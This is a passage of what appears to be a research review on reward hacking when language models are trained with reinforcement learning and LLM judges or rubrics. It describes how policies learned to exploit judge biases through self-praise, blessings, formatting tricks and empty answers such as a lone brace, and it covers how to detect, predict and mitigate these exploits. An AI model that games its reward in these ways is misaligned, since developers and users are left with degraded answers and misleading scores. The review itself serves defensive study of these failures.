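The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to accompany good answers. It is calculated over the first 60 steps as the odds that a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 10% of successful responses and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is $(0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83)$, or 0.54.

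Features with low odds ratios took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues explain that the quality reward and the bonus both reinforce a feature that accompanies good answers, but when a feature mostly accompanies bad answers, the policy has to move away from what it is otherwise learning to collect the bonus.

This mechanism is plausible but seems too weak to explain the whole delay. An odds ratio of 0.53 means success rates with and without self-praise differ by at most 16 percentage points. Even if every success scored 1 and every failure 0, self-praise would lower the average score by at most 0.16 points while earning a bonus of 0.5. The incentive would shrink by about a third, yet self-praise took four to seven times as long to spread as the lexical and tone features.

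Rarity may explain much of the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest it for the two settings without exploitation, since a blessing is unusual in an instruction-following task and a rigid format is unusual in medical advice. The odds ratio doesn't measure rarity, because a feature can have the same ratio whether it appears in one response in ten or one in ten thousand.

The pattern is also based on only six points, and their rank correlation of −0.83 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with bonus weights of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held at every weight, but their figures don't clearly support this. At a weight of 0.3, the HealthBench lexical feature had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format (0.79 against 0.88) but spread much sooner, at step 133 instead of 316. The same reversal appears at a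 weight of 1.0.

### Patterns that are hard to produce

In five of the six runs, the policy's use of the feature the judge favored surged within 100 steps of the onset. In the HealthBench lexical run, for example, it rose from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the difficulty of producing the pattern. They asked the untrained policy directly for each pattern 300 times and had the bias judges check the results. The policy succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical pattern, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. A policy that tends to attempt a difficult pattern still often fails to produce it, and those failures earn no bonus.

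The size of the bonus had little effect on this stage. The format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at all three weights. GRPO's normalization amplifies small differences in reward, which may be part of the reason. However, a larger bonus made the onset earlier, moving it from step 133 at a weight of 0.3 to step 70 at 1.0 in the lexical run.

### What the exploitation cost

The researchers tested the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, a benchmark of instruction following, and the medical policies on HealthBench:

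| Planted bias | VerInstruct policy on IFBench | Medical policy on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| None (clean judge only) | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Tone | Not exploited | 43.2 |
| Format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets. The medical policies that exploited the lexical and tone biases lost most of their improvement as a result, but still finished slightly above the untrained model.

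Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, did not detect some of this. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 on it, higher than the policy trained with the clean judge (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit also works on the benchmark's judge, as refusing to write did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Dating the onset from training logs

A developer with an ordinary judge can't separate the clean score from the bias, so Wang and colleagues built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent that needs only the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards saved during training, whereas the self-internalization gap requires the policy's own probabilities. The agent compares early responses with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, counts the suspected pattern at several training steps and then searches more closely where the count rises.

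The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with simple monitors that used Qwen3.5-plus to examine three responses at each of 16 fixed steps:

| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Runs with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude models | 269 to 420 | 0 |
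| Monitor at fixed steps | 217 over three runs | 3 |
| Same monitor, also shown the rewards | 300 over three runs | 3 |

The best version was off by 20 steps per run on average. Most of its error came from the format run, where the pattern spread gradually and the agent's estimate still fell within the range of plausible onsets. Claude Code did worse with the same model, so the agent's search procedure and tools probably made a difference.

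An agent can date an exploit accurately and still misidentify it. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the second version of the agent placed the onset at step 459, one step early, but described the exploit as a formatting template. Someone would still have to read the responses before deciding what to fix. An agent built on an older model recognized the exploit in the VerInstruct lexical run, but it compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

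All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The agent also analyzed logs from completed runs, which helps a developer choose an earlier checkpoint but doesn't test whether the agent could be used to stop a run in progress.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tried to identify the exploit before training. They used GRPO with no KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, with seven LLM judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. The candidate exploits were 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct.

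For each kind, they measured how often the starting policy writes it ($\hat{p}$) and how often the judge wrongly accepts it (its false positive rate, FPR). With $N$ responses per training step, here 256, the product gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

In one run, the policy wrote a lone brace in 2.5% of responses, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. The policy wrote "Thought process:" in 0.7% of responses, and the judge accepted it 86% of the time. The brace had an exposure of 4.3 and the phrase 1.5. The policy exploited the brace first, at step 40, although one would have predicted the phrase from the judge's acceptance rates alone.

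The researchers planted these patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data. Each one made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses among three starting policies. The same judge thus faced policies with different habits. In the main experiment, 12 runs ended in exploitation:

| Score measured before training | First exploit ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
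| False positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. It is computed here on the 24 runs with the four main judges. The false positive rate alone has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure, because it rules out the many patterns that a judge never accepts. Exposure is better at predicting which of the remaining patterns are exploited.

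Ordinary accuracy was a misleading guide to which judge would be exploited. Lyu and colleagues reused the fine-tuned verifier from *From Accuracy to Robustness* and the less accurate model it was built from. The fine-tuned verifier again fared worse. On hard problems, it was exploited in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original model. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%.

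In a stricter test, the researchers recorded their predictions before ten further runs. They named the first exploit correctly in nine, and in all nine the onset fell within the predicted window. Six of these runs started from policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In the run they got wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's average answer 26% of the time, so using the pattern barely increased the reward.

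Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs, each with one run on hard problems, which the policy solved once or twice in eight attempts before training, and one on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's reward was further above the group average on hard problems, and the exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantage would still be about twice as large.

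These results come from one small policy, with exploits that the researchers had planted and could recognize. They show that exposure predicts the order in which a policy exploits known patterns, but they don't show whether a larger policy would find exploits no one had listed.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wang and colleagues explain a feature's discovery by its association with good answers, while Lyu and colleagues explain it by how often the feature appears and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The association can't explain Lyu and colleagues' results, because all 14 of their patterns are wrong answers. Every pattern's odds ratio is therefore zero, yet policies exploited the patterns in a predictable order. In CHERRL, however, the second judge is meant to reward the planted feature whenever it appears, so acceptance rates should differ little between biases. That leaves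 frequency and the association with quality as possible explanations.

A single score could cover both by multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern by how much more reward the pattern earns than the policy's average response. A feature that accompanies good answers earns more in total, so the odds ratio would affect the second factor. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of this score that also accounts for GRPO's normalization and got an AUROC of 0.993, slightly above exposure's. The score fits their easy problems better than exposure does, where some patterns had high exposure but earned little more than ordinary answers.

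*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports a similar result from arithmetic tasks with planted errors. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its reward advantage. When the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

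Across different training recipes, however, how often a policy cheats at the start doesn't determine how soon cheating becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs in which policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters could cheat an automatic grader. Some policies that cheated more often before training took longer to start cheating in half their responses. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all changed the timing, which also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

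Deng and colleagues therefore fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller policy. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a cheating response and anything else, and learns how each batch changes them. Its median error in predicting the timing for eight untried recipes with the larger policy was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. The two findings are compatible because Lyu and colleagues kept the recipe nearly constant and compared patterns within a run.

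### What this means without a KL penalty

In a KL-free run, a rare exploit takes longer to emerge, but nothing in the objective keeps it rare. Lyu and colleagues found that halving a pattern's exposure roughly doubled the time until exploitation. Their fitted line gives 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 68 steps at an exposure of 4. Before fine-tuning, the policy's exposure to all 14 patterns together was below 0.03, for which the same line gives about 10,000 steps. That exposure is far outside the measured range, but the estimate illustrates why 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence that a longer run would be safe.

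Rarity seems to matter more here than in the idealized dynamics, which ignore sampling and where an exploit ten times rarer takes only a fixed amount of extra time. Across 14 exploits, Lyu and colleagues found that exposure tracked the timing somewhat better than the idealized formula did (absolute rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.73).

A large enough β could keep an exploit rare, but the exploits in these runs were fairly common from the start. The brace began at 2.5% of responses and scored about 0.48 higher than the average answer. By the idealized formula, β would need to exceed 0.13 just to keep it less common than ordinary answers. This estimate is untested, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues varied the penalty.

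Under the odds-ratio account, a feature that accompanies good answers spreads during a KL-free run while the policy is also improving, so an early rise in reward may reflect both, whereas a feature that accompanies bad answers may appear only after a long period of apparent progress. In the CHERRL self-praise runs, for example, the most damaging exploit was not yet visible at step 400.

Another exploit may later replace the first. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the judge accepted the first exploit less often than the other planted pattern, the other pattern later took over. For example, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace by step 300. Once nearly every response uses the first exploit, a pattern that the judge accepts more reliably gets a higher average reward, so training can shift to it if the policy still samples it. Exposure measured on the starting policy doesn't predict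 this shift.

The judge's error rates can change as well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Remeasuring exposure at later checkpoints would catch some of these changes. Lyu and colleagues measured the policy with 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, but their measurement covers only patterns someone has already thought to look for.

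## How can the reward itself be made harder to exploit?

A developer can try to remove the reward's weaknesses instead of restraining the policy that exploits them. The right fix depends on what is wrong with the reward. A judge may credit a response for something it doesn't contain, a rubric may leave out something that matters, or a reward that worked for early responses may become a poor guide to later ones. Most published fixes address only one or two of these failures. Most of the experiments behind them kept a KL penalty, so they don't directly test KL-free training.

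### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes one step in the reward calculation. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the method ignores a random share of the prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the weighted average from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all responses in a group because GRPO compares those responses with one another.

The method targets shortcuts that pay off every time. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt. Dropout makes such credit unreliable. Let $f$ be the share of criteria dropped, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ the difference between response $i$'s mark on that criterion and the group's average mark. Before GRPO's normalization, dropout multiplies each response's average lead over its group by $1-f$ and adds noise with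 variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Because the weights are squared, this noise is largest when a response's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 points and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If the method drops each criterion with probability one half, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16.

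The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on *RubricHub*'s medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions outside the training data. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard and the science questions from ResearchQA. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter policy's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

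| Criteria dropped | Medicine, training judge | Medicine, gold judge | Science, training judge | Science, gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 28.2 | 87.6 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 67.9 | 29.2 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 68.5 | 30.1 | 86.9 | 57.4 |

The training judge's scores barely differ with and without dropout, so a developer with only that judge would have seen no benefit. Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8, so stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. But finding the peak takes a gold judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

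The researchers recommend dropping 30–50% of the criteria. In medicine, the gold score was 28.7 at a drop rate of 20%, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%. They offer two reasons for this pattern. The first, which they present as an intuition and not an established mechanism, is that the noise that discourages single-criterion shortcuts is strongest at a drop rate $f$ of one half, where $f(1-f)$ is largest. The second is that at higher rates, too few criteria remain to cover what makes an answer good.

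The data fit this account only loosely, since 40% dropout did worse than 20%. Chance could explain much of the pattern. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout, and its gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains are no larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from single runs.

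Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which weakens independent dropout. At a rate of 50%, it removes both copies only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so both copies disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across both subjects and all three model sizes. The largest gain, however, comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated medical runs.

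Dropout can't supply a missing criterion or correct a judge's mistakes. Even with 50% dropout, the training judge credited the 8-billion-parameter policy with about 37% of the medical criteria and 30% of the science criteria that the gold judge rejected. The paper doesn't give a KL coefficient.

### Searching for gaps before training

Rubric gaps call for a different approach. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for them by attacking each rubric before training begins. One round of their method, RubricArmor, has three steps:

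1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes the failure.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it passes every criterion, another model, which can't see the rubric, checks that the failure is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves.

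The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the city's location.

A rubric's accuracy is how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. Across nine sets of questions, accuracy averaged 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible failures without writing any answers, accuracy was 71.7%, so the concrete answers matter. The repairs also helped weak judges, probably because the revised criteria state the facts needed to apply them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 63.4% to 71.5%.

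Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with a KL coefficient of 0.001. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.9% before training. Training raised this to 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones.

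Yang and colleagues describe these results as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. Their runs were also short, with about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128), whereas the gold score in *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run peaked only around step 240. The same language model also does the attacking, checking, repairing and reviewing, so a flaw it can't detect will stay in the rubric.

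### Telling the best answers apart

Zhang and colleagues also refine rubrics before training, but they compare strong answers instead of flawed ones. Their theory explains why. They assume that the true reward of the reference model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A function $f$ turns each true reward into a proxy reward, changing which responses get which scores but not the overall distribution. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ then has an average true reward of

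$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

Here $u$ is the proxy reward, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward behind it, and $w(u)$ is the weight that the policy puts on responses with that proxy reward. As $\beta$ shrinks, the weight concentrates on responses with the highest proxy rewards. The KL distance depends only on $\beta$, so policies can be compared at the same distance:

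| Error in the proxy reward | True reward at β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | True reward at β = 0.02 (2.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% of responses | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Reverses the order of the other 90% | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Errors among ordinary responses do more harm under the stronger penalty, but errors at the top matter more under the weaker one, because the policy then hardly ever produces ordinary responses. If $\beta$ falls further, the policy with the second error gets slightly worse, approaching 0.90, while its proxy reward keeps rising. The argument is therefore most relevant when the KL penalty is weak or absent. However, it assumes that equally good responses always get the same proxy reward, which isn't true when a particular phrase can fool the judge.

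GPT-4.1 improves rubrics by repeatedly comparing the two highest-scoring answers in a pool written by strong models and adding criteria that separate them. On one medical question, the top two answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, trained using GRPO with a KL penalty in the stated objective. In medicine, it won 21.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B after training on the initial rubrics and 34.4% after training on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs of strong answers. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4.1's preferences. But the HealthBench score, which is based on physicians' criteria, rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351.

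In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. They still missed many differences between strong answers. Their rankings of pairs of strong answers matched GPT-4.1's only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics reward including content far more than they penalize errors, and this kind of refinement may also add to that imbalance. GPT-4.1 more often added penalties in response to weaker answers and more often split criteria into parts in response to stronger ones.

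### Changing the rubric as the policy changes

A rubric written before training can't anticipate everything a policy will try. In a small test on a single prompt, the task was to write a survey of research on AI systems that retrieve documents. The policy's output was instead Python code, with a statement that the code would create the survey. Few people would think to write a criterion against that in advance.

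In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to a human-written rubric during training. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from either the reference model or the previous version of the policy. It looks for useful differences and signs of reward hacking, then turns them into about eight new criteria. If the judge applies every criterion correctly, the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria still missing from the rubric.

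They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and tested it on AlpacaEval:

| Training rubric | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the reference model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

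The added criteria raised the win rate by about eight points over the human-written rubric. But after adjustment for length, the best policy was only 3.3 points ahead of the untrained model. Much of the apparent improvement from rubric training probably came from longer answers, and the new criteria only partly corrected this.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all eight responses to a prompt and writes criteria that reward newly found information or penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The system keeps the initial criteria, which it bases on search results, and adds up to five of the new ones per prompt, choosing those on which the responses' scores vary most.

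Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The evolving criteria account for only a small part of this gain, since removing them lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by at most 2 points. Their benefit grew as training continued, as one would expect if fixed criteria become outdated. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better benchmark scores, so the evolving rubric remained an imperfect proxy. They kept a KL coefficient of 0.001 because it helped stabilize training.

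Choosing the criteria with the most varied scores doesn't work against an exploit that every response contains. A criterion against that exploit gives all the responses the same score, so the system discards it. Keeping it wouldn't help, because a score that all responses share gives GRPO no training signal. The system therefore has to catch an exploit while some responses still lack it.

*Rubric Dropout* reports a medical run that gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most. Its gold score was 27.0, slightly below the 28.2 for ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit those same criteria. Continually replacing the criteria, as Shao and colleagues do, may reduce this risk.

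### Limiting how much a high score counts

Reward shaping changes the number that training uses without changing the judge. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare a response's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference response to the same prompt, and use

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that the new response is better than the reference. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest where training starts. Moving from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward by 0.23, but moving from 4 to 5 points above it adds only 0.01, so very high scores offer little extra reward.

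One experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on either shaped or unshaped rewards and compared each policy with the model before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 70.8% with shaped rewards and 0.1% with unshaped rewards. The reward in these runs included a KL penalty. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as did capping the reward.

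The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement under PPO to more stable training of the network that estimates expected reward, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's normalization can also undo the shaping. If two responses score 4 and 5 points above the reference, the shaped rewards are 0.982 and 0.993, but the advantages are −1 and 1 with or without shaping. Shaping has more effect when a group mixes low and high scores. With scores of 0, 5 and 10 points above the reference, it shrinks the gap in advantage between the top two responses from 1.22 to 0.03.

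With one reference response per prompt, shaping never changes which of two responses scores higher, so an exploit that outscores a good answer before shaping still does afterward. LLM judges and rubrics usually give bounded rewards already, so shaping helps less in the KL-free recipes that use them.

Shaping can also mean adding separate rewards for desired behavior, but the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit each added component. For example, *DR Tulu* includes a small reward that reaches its maximum after three searches, whether or not they are useful.

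### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that they do not eliminate it, according to *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024). A cautious ensemble uses the lowest score, as in this invented example:

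| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Exploit that fools only A | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Taking the lowest score blocks the exploit that only model A overrates, while averaging still ranks that exploit above the good answer. Neither method blocks the error that all three models share. Taking the lowest score also gives a good answer a low score if any one model underrates it.

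Shared errors are common in practice. Zhou found them even in a panel of judges from different families, and reward models built from the same preference data probably share even more.

Running every member of an ensemble on every response takes a lot of compute. WARM, a method from 2024, avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. In Fu and colleagues' PPO experiment, the policy trained with WARM won 60.7% of comparisons, compared with 0.1% for the single unshaped reward model and 70.8% for the shaped reward. Ono and colleagues' method of weighting each response beat an ensemble in most settings.

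### Retraining on fresh samples

Retraining the reward model directly addresses a stale reward. In its 2022 work, Anthropic periodically collected new human comparisons and updated the preference model, and iterative GRPO also retrains its reward model. Zhang and colleagues call retraining the standard remedy but describe it as costly and slow.

Evolving rubrics are an easier alternative to retraining the judge, because a language model only has to write new criteria. But a judge that misreads the old criteria will probably misread the new ones too. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, the model their policy started from, as both the criteria writer and the judge. The average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with GPT-4.1 and its smaller version in those roles. This suggests that the method can improve benchmark scores without a stronger judge, but it doesn't show how many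 of the weaker judge's errors the policy exploited.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Remedy | Extra cost | Failure it mainly addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Judge error, when a policy relies on a few criteria | Missing criteria |
| RubricArmor | Several rounds of model calls per prompt, once | Incomplete rubric | Flaws the attacker misses, new behavior during training |
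| Comparing strong answers | Answers from strong models and a few comparisons per prompt, once | Incomplete rubric | Judge error, new behavior during training |
| Evolving rubrics | Model calls throughout training | Stale reward and incomplete rubric | Judge error |
| Bounded reward | A score for at least one reference response per prompt | Judge error that produces extreme scores | Exploits that outrank good answers |
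| Ensemble | Several reward models to train, and usually to run | Judge error that the models don't share | Shared errors, missing criteria |
| Retraining the reward model | New labels and repeated training | Stale reward | Errors in the labels |

Judge errors that several models share are the hardest to remove. Repairing the rubric can make a judge's task easier but can't guarantee that the judge will apply the criteria correctly. For a missing criterion, RubricArmor is a reasonable first choice because its extra work comes before training and the repaired rubric can be reused. Yang and colleagues suggest it would complement dropout and evolving rubrics, but they did not test the combination.

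## How do published training recipes combine verifiable and learned rewards?

Developers now train most large reasoning models with both verifiable and learned rewards. Their technical reports usually give the KL setting for mathematics and code, where several developers dropped the penalty. Few reports give it for the later stages, in which a reward model or an LLM judge grades chat and writing. For those stages, developers mostly describe other safeguards, such as using the learned reward for only a few hundred steps or combining it with rule-based rewards.

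These reports describe what developers chose and observed. They rarely include two runs that differ only in the KL coefficient β, so a model's good results don't prove that its KL setting was right.

### DeepSeek-R1: a short dose of learned reward

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which many KL-free recipes set out to reproduce, with a KL penalty. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its coefficient β was 0.001, and the current policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The run of 10,400 steps therefore had 26 rounds. Under the idealized formula for resets, 26 rounds at 0.001 give the same policy as one round at about 0.00004, so the difference from a KL-free recipe was probably slight. DeepSeek updated the reference because a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and updating it left room to explore while keeping training stable.

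Clipping added little restraint. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, ε was 10, so a token could become 11 times as probable before the clip applied. The lower limit was −9, which had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The researchers found that a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

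One published recipe used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. Retraining the models would also have taken a lot of computation.

General requests left them no such choice, so R1's second reinforcement learning stage added two learned rewards:

- *Helpfulness.* DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of responses four times each, in random order, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They balanced the lengths of winners and losers so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long answers. It graded only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.
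- *Safety.* A second model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It graded the reasoning as well as the summary.

DeepSeek's second stage lasted 1,700 steps and used learned preference rewards only in the last 400. It kept most of the first stage's settings, probably including the KL coefficient, β = 0.001, which DeepSeek doesn't restate. If the batch size also stayed the same, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, some of them reasoning problems. The policy therefore saw at most about a fifth of the dataset's 66,000 general prompts.

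DeepSeek limited the learned rewards in this way because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A plot in the report shows the helpfulness reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. The decline is convincing because contest problems have objective answers. But the reward model was trained only on non-reasoning prompts, so the decline is outside its training domain, and the plot doesn't show whether chat answers also got worse.

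The released model avoided this decline. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the whole second stage. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Those two gains are harder to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks and DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The policy may partly have learned to write responses that LLM judges rate highly under that prompt.

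In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used human annotation to create supervised training examples and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. They call scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. Limiting the number of steps is a form of early stopping, which was also the main effect of the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

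### DeepSeek-V3.2: a repaired penalty

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was training with learned rewards for much longer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage of thousands of steps that mixes reasoning, tool use and general requests. DeepSeek grades the first two with rules and general requests with an LLM judge, using a separate rubric for each prompt. It merged the stages because training on one kind of task after another tends to erase earlier skills.

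This recipe keeps the KL penalty in its objective and corrects the estimate that GRPO uses for it. As before, let $u$ be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\big(u - \log u - 1\big)$$

The new factor in front equals one when the policy has just generated the token, so it doesn't change the value of the penalty at that moment. It does change the gradient. Without the factor, the token's log-probability has a pull of $1 - u$ on it. With the factor, the pull becomes

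$$(u - \log u - 1) + (1 - u) = -\log u$$

which is the logarithm of how much more probable the token has become, as it should be for the true KL divergence. Two examples show the difference:

| Change in a token's probability | Pull with the original estimate | Pull with the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.001 to 0.5 | 1.0 downward | 6.2 downward |
| From 0.5 to 0.001 | 499 upward | 6.2 upward |

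DeepSeek made the correction because of cases like the second, where huge pulls on rarely sampled tokens destabilize training. The first case matters more for exploitation, because in that case a rare exploit has become common.

The recipe also computes the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Together, these two changes remove the main reasons GRPO's penalty is weaker than you would expect from its coefficient.

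DeepSeek's researchers give no coefficients for the penalty, so its strength is unknown. They found that different domains benefit from different strengths and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none, but they don't name the domains that need more. Judge-graded requests are a natural guess, though the passage discusses performance and stable training, not exploitation.

The same recipe also uses KL divergence to filter out some stale responses. It drops a response from training if the response scored below its group's average and the policy has since moved too far from the version that generated it. This filter does not keep the policy near its starting point, so a reader who finds "KL" in a recipe still has to check which two models it compares.

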